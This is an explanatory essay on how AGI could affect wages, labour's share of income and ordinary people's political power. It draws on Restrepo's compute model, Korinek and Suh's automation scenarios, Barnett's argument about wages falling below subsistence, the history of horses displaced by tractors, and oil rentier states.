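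How far pay falls also depends on competition among AI suppliers. Under the rule above, if a supplier without rivals charged 2 for a copy instead of 1, people could earn twice as much alongside it. Customers would pay more, and the supplier would keep the difference. Competition among suppliers would lower prices for everyone but remove that protection for workers.

Firms also compete for workers. As long as some tasks still need people, firms that save money by using AI for the rest have more reason to bid for people who can do those tasks. Market pressure can therefore raise these workers' pay, even while it lowers the pay of people whom AI can replace. Competition would impoverish workers in general only if AI were cheaper than people at almost all the other work they could do, and if there were enough compute to run it.

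## An economy in which AI can do all work

If AI becomes cheaper than people at almost everything, how much people can earn depends on how much compute there is to run AI. Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, models wages in an economy where AI can do all work and the supply of compute never stops growing. His model leaves out layoffs and lost sales, and describes the economy after everyone has adjusted. In this model, people could still have jobs, and total wages could be higher than in a world without AI, but labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

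Restrepo first assumes that AGI exists, meaning that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. That amount may be enormous, so a task that AI can do may still not be worth automating. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as compute. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch. An AI therapist might lack something that a person has, but Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for it by providing a system that has perfect knowledge of the patient, never tires and is available at any hour.

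He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. The world's computers could together perform about 10^15 operations a second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007, and can now perform about 10^21.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy would stop growing, or the work's value would rise without limit, unless people or machines did more and more of it. His likely examples include producing energy and food, delivering goods, doing science and keeping order. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it and the work's value stays within a limit. He suggests hospitality, the arts, customer support and perhaps his own job as an academic economist as examples.

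In the long run, AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people produced all the energy and AI did everything else. As compute grew, the economy could make more of everything except energy, which would become extremely scarce. Some compute would then be worth more in energy production than anywhere else, so firms would use it there. People might still produce energy alongside AI, but the economy would no longer depend on them for it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because compute is worth more elsewhere.

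### What an hour of work is worth

Imagine an economy that makes only custom chairs, each worth $25. A person needs an hour to design a chair and another hour to build it. AI needs half a unit of compute to design a chair and 2 units to build it with a robot. People have 100 hours to work.

AI alone uses 2.5 units of compute per chair, so a unit of compute is worth $10. Someone who builds for an hour saves 2 units of compute, which can make another $20 worth of chairs, so her wage is $20. An hour of designing would save only half a unit, worth $5, so people spend all their time building.

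Restrepo derives the same rule for any number of tasks, provided that all of them are bottlenecks:

1. For each task, the amount of work done is X = L + Q/α. L is the hours that people spend on it, Q is the compute that AI spends on it, and α is the compute AI needs to replace an hour of human work.
2. Multiplying by α gives αX = Q + αL, which measures people's work and AI's work in the same unit, compute.
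3. Adding up all the tasks gives the economy's total resources, which are all its compute plus the compute that people's work saves.
4. If doubling every kind of work doubles output, output is a constant, A, times those total resources.
5. People add most by doing whichever task they are able to do that would cost AI the most compute. Restrepo calls that amount of compute their compute-equivalent units, or CEU.

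If H is the number of hours that people with each skill can work, and Q now stands for all the compute in the economy, output is

Y = A·(Q + Σ CEU·H)

An extra hour of work therefore adds A·CEU, which is the wage in a competitive market. In the chair economy, A is $10, CEU is 2 and H is 100. The table also covers the cases where AI can do nothing or can only design.

| What AI can do | Units of compute | Output | Hourly wage | Labour share |
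|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $1,250 | $12.50 | 100% |
| Design only | 100 | $2,500 | $25 | 100% |
| Everything | 100 | $3,000 | $20 | 67% |
| Everything | 1,000 | $12,000 | $20 | 17% |
| Everything | 10,000 | $102,000 | $20 | 2% |

Once AI can do all work, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves wages and working hours unchanged, but labour's share of income falls from 67% to 2%. Almost all the extra income goes to the owners of the compute.

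More efficient AI doesn't lower the wage either. If AI needed only a tenth as much compute for both tasks, an hour of building would save 0.2 units instead of 2, but each unit would be worth $100 instead of $10. The wage would still be $20. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell makes this point in reply to people who ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could do that much, it would be very valuable. The break-even rule for a single firm doesn't account for this because one firm is too small to affect the price of compute.

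Labour's share would still fall. If AI were ten times as efficient, 100 units of compute would produce $12,000 worth of chairs, the same as with ten times as much compute, and people would earn 17% of that.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If AI needed that many operations to do a person's work, all of today's computers could replace at most 100,000 people. Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match 8 billion brains. But AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for many jobs, so these figures are a poor guide to when labour's share of income would fall.

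People who still do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because firms would otherwise use AI. Such work may therefore offer stable jobs, but its pay can't keep rising with the economy.

In Restrepo's model, wages can rise if AI also does scientific research, because better technology multiplies the output of both people and compute. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and ideas become harder to find at a rate that limits technological progress to 10% a year. Under Restrepo's formulas, wages then grow by 10% a year and output by 30%. People get steadily richer while labour's share of income still approaches zero, so this would be relative disempowerment at most.

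### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below what they were before AI. Suppose 1% of workers move to a zone without AGI and work as people did before it existed. They would produce as much per hour as they used to, $12.50 in the chair economy, and the rest of the economy would lose the $20 an hour they were adding there. In Restrepo's model, markets already arrange work to maximize output, so no such move can increase the total. Wages with AGI must therefore be at least as high as wages without it.

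The proof covers workers as a group, so people with a particular skill can still lose. It also compares AGI with a world that has no automation at all. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that workers might not gain if the comparison starts from today's partly automated economy. In the chair economy, when AI can only design, people do all the building and nobody can make more chairs without them. They earn $25 an hour. When AI can also build, output rises from $2,500 to $3,000, but the wage falls to $20, which is still above the $12.50 people earn without automation.

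The proof also requires that only compute and human skill are scarce. If people in the zone need land or energy, they have to pay as much for it as the AI economy would. Restrepo accepts that his argument then fails for wages, but says that total income from wages and those other resources would still rise. That helps people who own some of the resources, but not people who have only their labour to sell.

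A shortage of tools can cause the same problem. In one of Trammell's models, investors can put capital either into tools for people or into robots that work alone. Suppose workers and tools each earn half of what they produce together. If robots become twice as profitable, investors move money out of tools until the remaining tools are twice as profitable too. With so few tools left, wages halve. Wages would hold steady only if technology also made workers twice as productive. Wages can therefore fall even if land and energy are plentiful, because most people can't produce much without equipment.

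### Gradual and sudden transitions

The path to AGI depends on whether AI's abilities or the supply of compute limits automation. Suppose AI could do everything from the start but compute was scarce. In the chair economy, firms would first use AI for design, where it saves the most human time. As compute grew, pay would rise from $12.50 to $20 without reaching $25. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout such a transition. Pay for a particular skill can dip while AI takes over one of its tasks, but workers move gradually to other tasks.

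If compute is plentiful and only AI's abilities limit automation, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. People with skills that AI still lacks earn more because they are scarce, as the chair builders did at $25. They lose that premium at once when AI learns their last remaining task. Pay could rise sharply in one occupation while it collapsed in another, and nobody would know in advance which occupation would lose its premium next.

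Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two. A new AI ability in customer support or programming can reach every user within weeks, whereas somebody has to build each robotaxi. Sudden falls in pay are therefore more likely in office work than in manual work.

### Whether human tasks run out

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens if AI never learns to do everything. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks confused, and rank them by complexity, measured by the compute they require. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

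Writing instructions for AI models is a new occupation, but Korinek and Suh point out that it consists of old tasks, such as reading a text and deciding whether it is good enough. A new job protects workers only if it includes at least one small task that machines can't yet do.

If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse. If it has no limit, people always have something left to do, and their pay depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation lowers pay by crowding people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises it by making everything else more plentiful, so that the tasks only people can do become more valuable.

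The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas to the illustrative values they use in their simulations.

| Share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year | Yearly wage growth | Yearly output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse | 18% |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a point. At 15% a year, wages still grow, but output grows three times as fast, so labour's share of output approaches zero. (Korinek and Suh say it approaches one, but their growth rates imply the opposite.) Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation. There are then too few tasks left for people, so some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the return on a machine.

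Wages can therefore collapse before AI can do everything. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another, AI quickly automates most tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make people scarce again. A worker who lost her income in the second year would need another source of income until then.

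These averages can hide large differences between people. In a model by Korinek and Suh where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars earns more and more while most people's pay falls. They also find that slowing automation could raise wages, but the economy would forgo an ever larger share of its potential output.

In Korinek and Suh's main model, the wage after full automation is exactly what it would be if machines could do nothing. This agrees with Restrepo's proof, but it also shows how weak the proof's guarantee is. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the final wage is 64% below its initial level, because so much of what people earn today depends on machines that require human labour.

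Trammell argues that the size of this fall is arbitrary. Economists can fit a model to today's economy and then represent full automation in several equally reasonable ways, each giving a different final wage. Wages could even rise above today's level if robots took a lot of capital to build compared with the tools that make people productive. Korinek and Suh give a good account of how wages could collapse, but their 64% figure shouldn't be read as a forecast.

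### Physical work

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't match people at outlining cats in photographs until the 2010s (Erdil 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*). The pattern may not be a reliable law, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* questions it, but robots are still far more expensive than people for most manual tasks.

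*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) adds to Restrepo's model the difference in how much compute AI needs for mental and physical work. In its example, the two kinds of work are equally important, but an hour of physical work takes AI ten million times as much compute as an hour of mental work. Compute grows by 22% a year. AI can take over all the mental work after about 12 years, but doesn't start on physical work until year 92. In the 80 years between, people do all the physical work and earn half of all income.

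The dates depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, AI would start doing physical work in year 27. Bara puts labour's share at zero by year 100, whereas Restrepo's formula gives about 17%, because the share falls gradually as compute grows.

Bara presents this as a correction to Restrepo, who he says assumes that all tasks cost AI the same, but Restrepo's costs already vary from task to task. A task that is expensive for AI only delays the fall in labour's share of income. Labour's share would avoid this fall only if some essential physical task were impossible for AI at any cost, or if compute stopped growing.

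Compute could stop growing or grow more slowly. Thompson and colleagues cite data showing that the performance of microprocessors per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

### Human work that people insist on

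People may also want some work done by a person even if AI could do it. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that wages could keep growing after full automation becomes possible if there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs". If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only humans could provide, labour would keep at least a tenth of all income, however much compute there was. Restrepo counters that few people would insist on a human doctor if AI could save their child. This seems right for medicine but less so for sport.

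Checking AI's work could be a much larger source of human work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reply directly to Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* that "humans will indeed be missed". They argue that the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but the cost of verifying the result doesn't fall nearly as fast, because people have limited time and experience. Growth would then depend on how much AI work people can check.

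Restrepo's results would not hold if production required even a little checking that only people could do. Suppose each chair needs 36 seconds of human inspection. In 100 hours of work, people can inspect 10,000 chairs, worth $250,000. Once there is enough compute to make that many, more compute is worth nothing, and the inspectors receive all the income, or $2,500 an hour. If AI could then inspect chairs at almost no cost, the inspectors' pay would fall to about $20 an hour.

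Catalini and colleagues expect firms to find it profitable to use unchecked AI work, because other people bear much of the damage when it goes wrong. They therefore want laws that make firms liable for that damage. They also expect human checking to weaken over time, as firms train fewer beginners and today's experts provide the data that trains AI to replace them.

Catalini and colleagues' argument fails if AI can also do the checking. They doubt that it can do so safely, because an AI inspector may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. But the software company that doubled its output let AI do much of the checking without obvious loss of quality, so AI can probably take over many routine checks. Restrepo treats verification as one more kind of work that AI can do at some cost. If he is right, verification delays the fall in labour's share of income, as physical work does.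 But if humans must keep doing some of the verification, people could keep a large share of income even in a very automated economy.

### Whether comparative advantage protects wages

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people can still earn good wages even if AI can do every task, because compute will be too valuable to spend on work that people can do. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour in medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200. It still makes sense to employ the human doctor, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith expects this opportunity cost to rise without limit, since AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more of what AI can do.

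The example works only while $2,000 engineering work remains to be done. As compute grows, AI finishes the most valuable work and moves on to less valuable work. Once the best remaining use of that compute is worth only $500, AI starts seeing patients. If one AI appointment is as good as five with the human doctor, she can't charge more than $100 for each of hers. In Restrepo's model, growth raises both the demand for compute and its supply, so the value of compute settles at a fixed level. In the chair economy, it stays at $10 a unit whether there are 100 units or 10,000.

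People specialise in what they are relatively best at, so in the chair economy they only build. But if AI only designed, it could use at most 50 of the 10,000 available units of compute, because people can build just 100 chairs. The other 9,950 units would stand idle. Restrepo points out that in David Ricardo's original theory of comparative advantage, which concerned trade between countries, only one of the two countries has to specialise completely. A very large country that trades with a small one makes both goods, and its own costs determine their prices. AI is in the large country's position when compute is abundant, so it both designs and builds, and its costs determine the price of each.

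When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. They require a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people, such as a legal restriction on data centres. In Restrepo's model, such a cap would slow the fall in labour's share but wouldn't raise total wages, because growth in compute never lowers them. Better algorithms would also weaken the protection, since they let the same data centres do more work. A cap makes more sense if AI competes with people for land and energy, which is Smith's greatest worry.

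Barnett (2025) makes a simpler objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to pay for food. People might still live well on other income, as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) emphasise in *Life after work*.

In the chair economy, the wage can't fall below $12.50 however good AI becomes at either task, because people could always go back to making chairs by themselves. Their comparative advantage in building doesn't guarantee that wage. If chairs also required wood, and AI's owners bid up its price, people working by themselves would earn less than $12.50, and their wages could keep falling even though they still had a comparative advantage in building.

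## Horses, and whether wages could fall below the cost of living

Machines eventually took over almost all the work that horses did. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and 3 million in 1960. In the table, these counts come from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007), and the estimates of tractors' share of pulling power on farms come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

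| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | – |
| 1910 | 24.0 | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

The decline in England began earlier. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the number of working horses there peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924.

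### Why the decline took so long

Steam railways took some work from horses but created more. Within three years of the railway opening between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, decades of evidence supported the prediction that horses would always find new work. *Learning more from horse employment history*, a post by the economist Tim H on the online forum LessWrong, uses this history to show that the usual reasons for optimism about human work once applied to horses too.

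The first commercial petrol tractors went on sale in 1902, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. They weighed 9 to 14 tonnes and were good at ploughing, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could do both arrived only in the mid-1920s. Rubber tyres, which made tractors useful for hauling, arrived in 1932. Until then, most farmers who bought a tractor still needed horses. As late as 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals.

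Horses also became cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode found that the price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Hay prices fell too, partly because tractors reduced the demand for feed. These lower prices worked like a pay cut and kept horses competitive for longer. This mattered most in the South, where tractors were not yet suited to cotton and farmers could buy horses that northern farms and cities no longer wanted.

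Breeders reacted much faster than farmers did. When the price of a grown horse fell 10% relative to the cost of raising one, and stayed there, breeders produced 7–9% fewer foals for each horse alive. By about 1930 they were raising only half the foals needed to replace the horses that died. The average working animal was 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 in 1935. In 1925 there were only a sixth fewer horses and mules than in 1915, but tractors already provided most of the new pulling power farmers bought.

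Farmers mostly kept the horses they had and stopped replacing them, much as American employers in 2026 keep their staff and hire few beginners. Total numbers can therefore fall only slightly while people almost completely change what they invest in. The resemblance doesn't prove that AI is causing the weak hiring.

### When work is worth less than its keep

A horse needed the crops from about three acres each year, as well as shelter, a vet and someone to look after it. In 1944 American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules, or about 63 hours per animal, going by the count in Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). By 1956, two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than 10 days a year. They still had to feed the animals every day, whereas a tractor costs little when idle.

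Tim H gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (for example, 5 tons for one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer has three acres to plough and sells any hauling capacity that is left. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor ploughs the other two acres in two fifths of the day and hauls 30 ton-miles in the rest of it. Without the horse, the tractor has to plough all three acres and hauls only 20 ton-miles, so the horse adds 10 ton-miles a day.

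Suppose a horse costs $1.50 a day to keep and hauls 10 ton-miles a day. At 20 cents a ton-mile it brings in $2, so the farmer keeps it. If more tractors bring the price of hauling down to 10 cents, the horse brings in only $1 and the farmer is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that this wage would not have covered the horse's feed.

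Readers of Tim H's post reasonably asked why the value of a horse's work fell even faster than the cost of its keep, given that tractors made feed cheaper. Tim H tentatively answers that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper, but accepts that this difference weakens the comparison with people, because AGI could lower the cost of nearly everything a person needs. A person whose pay fell by half would be no worse off if the cost of living also fell by half.

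### Leontief's comparison with workers

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, made the comparison between horses and workers famous. He wrote in 1983 that feeding horses fewer oats could not have delayed their replacement by tractors (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). He meant that workers could not save their jobs for long by accepting lower wages. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), he had argued that a general wage cut would slow the adoption of machines only for a time, because the machines would keep improving.

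Leontief also showed that productivity figures can mislead. If the harvest had stayed the same from 1920 to 1960, the harvest per horse would have risen eightfold, but only because so few horses were left. The rise would not mean that horses had become more valuable. Rising output per worker in the industries that use AI most could mislead in the same way.

His forecast that unemployment would rise steadily was wrong. He published it again in September 1982, when the American unemployment rate was above 10%, but the rate has since spent long periods below 5.5%. Conversable Economist gives him more credit for expecting that the gains from technology would be very unequal. The failure is evidence against his timing more than against the comparison with horses, because computers in 1982 could take over far fewer tasks from people than tractors could eventually take over from horses.

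#### People can learn new work

The best evidence for this reply is the tractor, which displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving the labour of 1.7 million farm workers, equal to 24% of those still employed on farms. Many displaced workers moved to cities and took jobs in factories, shops and offices. The horses had no other work to move to, because engines could do everything people wanted from a working horse.

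People were safe because they could do things that engines couldn't. AGI would, by definition, remove that difference. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, also reject the hope that endless human wants will guarantee jobs. They point out that demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900, but that growth didn't keep horses in work.

In 2015, they expected dexterity, common sense and ideas to keep people useful for at least another decade, and they were right about the decade. Dexterity now looks like the safer advantage, because AI writes most of the code at leading firms while robots remain too expensive for most manual tasks.

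Brynjolfsson and McAfee have more confidence in people's desire to deal with other people, such as bartenders and teachers. Horses offer some support for this. The United States had about 9.2 million of them in 2003, by one industry count in Kilby, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. The horse population had recovered substantially over half a century, but only to about a third of its peak.

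#### People can own property and vote

Unlike horses, people can own shares, land or a business, and so can gain from the machines that take their jobs. Leontief's example was a prosperous Iowa farm family that worked far fewer hours than fifty years earlier and earned perhaps less for its labour, but lived much better on the return from its machinery. Conversable Economist notes that the example leaves out the roughly nine in ten neighbours who had left farming.

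Leontief answered his own comparison by saying that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can also revolt. Another difference is that horse numbers fell because owners chose to breed fewer, and nobody makes that choice for people. These replies are about how people could live without well-paid work, and they give no reason to think that work would stay well paid.

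### Barnett's argument

Barnett argues that AGI could make an hour of human work worth less than a person needs to live on, as happened to the horse. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

A is the level of technology and K is ordinary capital, such as factories, tools and roads. L is labour, which includes AI because AGI can do anything a worker can. W is land, energy or anything else that is essential and that investment can't increase. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling L, K and W together doubles output. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds:

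wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI makes labour ten times as plentiful and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 40% of its original level (10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.40). If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls to about 79% of its original level (10^(−0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.79). Every figure in the table starts at 100.

| | Output | Wage | Rent per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
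| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten times the labour | 398 | 40 | 398 |
| Ten times the labour and capital | 794 | 79 | 794 |
| The same, with technology 26% better | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the third row, everyone has as many tools as before but only a tenth as much land. The wage falls by about 21%, although the economy is almost eight times as large. A 26% improvement in technology would cancel the fall.

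Even then, rent has risen tenfold, so a day's pay rents only a tenth as much land. Better technology can't change this in Barnett's formula, because it raises wages and rents by the same percentage.

Barnett expects two kinds of scarcity at different times. Soon after AGI arrives, ordinary capital may be the scarce input. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a great deal of planning and a long struggle to get permits. Wages could then fall quickly, as in the second row. But AI could also help build railways and do research, and Barnett thinks this could keep wages steady or rising for many years.

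He expects technology to stop improving in the long run. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows enough, it can no longer make up for the shortage of land and energy, and every further increase in AI labour lowers the wage.

#### How far wages would have to fall

Neither kind of scarcity brings wages to subsistence quickly unless AI labour grows enormously. Suppose pay starts at twenty times what a person needs to live. If capital doesn't grow at all, labour has to grow about 1,800-fold to bring pay down to subsistence. If capital keeps up with labour, both have to grow ten-trillion-fold without any improvement in technology. At 30% growth a year, that would take more than a century.

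These figures assume that the price of food and housing moves with the price of everything else. If the cost of living were just the rent on a fixed amount of land, pay would reach subsistence after labour had grown only twentyfold. The real path would lie in between, since better farming gets more food from each acre. It would also depend on how much AI competes for the same land. Data centres could go where people can't farm, perhaps at sea. Energy is harder to keep separate, because people and machines can use the same electricity.

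The formula also fixes land's share of income at 10%, however scarce land becomes. If machines and labour are poor substitutes for land, land's share would rise as it became scarcer, and wages would fall faster than in the table.

Horses lost their work even though they were getting cheaper to keep. In the long run Barnett describes, a person's cost of living could rise while her wages fall, because the machines that replace her also use the resources she needs to live.

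### Why subsistence would no longer be a floor

In the Malthusian economy, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger then reduced the number of workers until pay recovered.

Suppose a person needs $20 a day to live, and an AI system that does the same work costs $2 a day, including electricity and the replacement of worn-out hardware. If the wage for this work is $10 a day, nobody can live on it, and people without other income starve or depend on help. But each AI system earns its owner $8 a day, so investors build more of them. The supply of labour grows even though there are fewer human workers, and the wage keeps falling until it approaches $2.

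The lower limit on wages is then the cost of running AI. Barnett expects this to be less than a person's cost of living, because people didn't evolve for office or factory work. They get tired, forget things and lose concentration, so an AI system that used as much energy as a person could still get more done. This is plausible for mental work, but he doesn't estimate the cost.

As AI systems multiply, their demand for land and energy raises the price of both, and the cost of running them might rise from $2 to $4. That would raise the wage floor, but it would help people very little if the same price increases had made their food and heating more expensive.

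#### Earlier versions

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in his paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers at first do only the few jobs they are best at. They make other work more valuable, so human wages rise. As computers take over most jobs, the effect of replacing workers can outweigh this gain, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson's result doesn't depend on land running out, because the falling price of machines that can do the same work is enough to push wages down.

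In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also used the history of horses. Carriages and ploughs first made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced them. He described digital workers whose owners copy them until their pay only just covers the cost of the computers they run on. People could not live on such wages, but he thought those who owned even a little capital could become rich, because the economy would be much larger and nearly all income would go to owners of capital.

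### How likely this is

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are his own judgement, and he doesn't derive them from the formula. He allows for laws that protect human workers, for customers who prefer people, and for the possibility that technology keeps wages up.

His argument about the limits of technology does little to support the shorter forecast. He believes we are still far from those limits, so a collapse within 20 years would have to come from a shortage of ordinary capital or from something the formula leaves out. The argument better supports the claim that wages will fall eventually, if AI labour keeps growing after progress has slowed.

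#### Trammell's conditions

Trammell reaches nearly the same conditions as Barnett but thinks people assume them too readily. A shortage of natural resources reliably lowers wages only if AI is an almost perfect substitute for people. If people and machines are even somewhat more productive when they work together, adding machines can make people's work more valuable.

In one of his formulas, machines can produce everything alone, but people still contribute something different. If people and machines start out equally plentiful and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold, wages rise 5.5-fold while labour's share of income falls from 50% to 9%. Adding a fixed resource, such as land, with a 10% share of income reduces the rise in wages to about fourfold. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, wages would fall by about a third with the same fixed resource. A small remaining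 difference between people and AI can therefore affect wages more than the shortage of land does.

Trammell also points out that only a small part of today's income goes to the owners of natural resources, so he considers resource scarcity a weak force for now. He worries more that investors will put their money into robots instead of tools for people. If a third of what people and tools produce together goes to the owners of the tools, his formulas imply that wages hold steady only if the technology that helps people improves at least half as fast as the robots do.

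Tim H considers a case where production that uses human workers improves by 1–2% a year and fully automated production improves by 10%. In Trammell's model, wages would then fall by 3–4% a year and reach a twentieth of their starting level after 75 to 100 years. This doesn't require a shortage of land, so it is a more convincing route to very low wages within a century than Barnett's fixed resources. The argument could still fail if AI also invented much better tools for people, which might happen if firms had a reason to want them.

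#### Machines as capital

Some critics object that Barnett should count AI as capital, because people own it and invest in it like any other machine. In his formula, more capital raises wages. Power looms also replaced weavers, and wages in general went up. But looms needed people to run them, and the factories needed clerks, mechanics and drivers. The objection is weaker the more of those jobs AI can do.

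Others ask who would buy the goods if nobody could live on a wage. As with the layoff trap, part of the answer is that the owners of AI, land and other capital could spend or invest the money instead.

These critics also think it would be odd to worry about starvation in an economy rich enough to approach the limits of technology. Barnett largely agrees, since people could live on income other than wages, but he doesn't rule out that they could lose their wealth to confiscation or revolution. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) asks more narrowly what would happen to people who own no property if the work of one more person, like that of one more horse, became worth less than the cost of their upkeep.

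## Oil states and the political power of people whose labour is not needed

People, unlike horses, can vote, own property and revolt. The last step of the disempowerment argument is that they would lose much of this influence if nobody needed their work. No country has yet tested this with AI. The nearest cases are countries whose governments depend on oil revenue. Oilfields employ few people, and their revenue lets a government fund itself without taxing most of its citizens.

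Political scientists call these countries rentier states, after rent, meaning income from owning something scarce. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) quotes a definition with three parts: the money comes from foreign buyers, it goes directly to the government, and only a few people help to produce it. An economy run by AI would also need few people to produce its income, but the money would not go directly to the government, because private companies own the leading AI systems and a government has to tax them to get a share.

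A government that relies on taxes needs people who earn money, and it needs most of them to pay willingly, so they can demand schools, courts or a vote in return. Rulers with oil revenue can ignore such demands. This is one version of the resource curse, the theory that natural wealth can harm a country's politics, economy and society.

### What oil does to democracy

Ross looked at 114 countries that were autocracies in 1960 or when they later became independent. The more oil income per person a country had, the less of the period up to 2006 it spent as a democracy. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 other studies also found that oil harms democracy.

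Most of this research finds that oil helps autocracies survive. The evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that applies the experience of oil states to AI, cites Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

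Some political scientists dispute even the effect on autocracies. They argue that events particular to the Middle East and North Africa kept autocrats in power there, and that researchers mistook a regional pattern for a worldwide effect of oil. Most of the oil-rich countries that never became democratic are in that region, and the Gulf states were monarchies before they had oil. But Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia are also oil-rich countries that never became democratic, so the region can't be the whole explanation. Oil probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but not reliably enough to be a general rule.

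Researchers also disagree about why oil has this effect, and for AI the reason matters more than the size of the effect. Rulers with oil may stay in power because they don't need taxpayers, but they may also use the money to buy support or pay for more police. Ross finds that minerals other than oil don't seem to protect autocrats, although they too can bring in money without broad taxation. The effect of oil appeared only after the 1970s, possibly because governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies around then and began to keep much more of the profit. If so, the political effect depends on who collects the money as well as on how few people it takes to produce it.

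### Why some oil states look after their people

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money. This comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length.

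Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare to stay in power when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Neither ruler depended much on his people's labour, so a need for workers can't explain why Omani children fared so much better. People without economic leverage can therefore still be treated well if they can threaten their rulers in some other way.

Norway had a different protection, because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press long before it found oil. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, so a 3% annual return would come to about $9,000 each.

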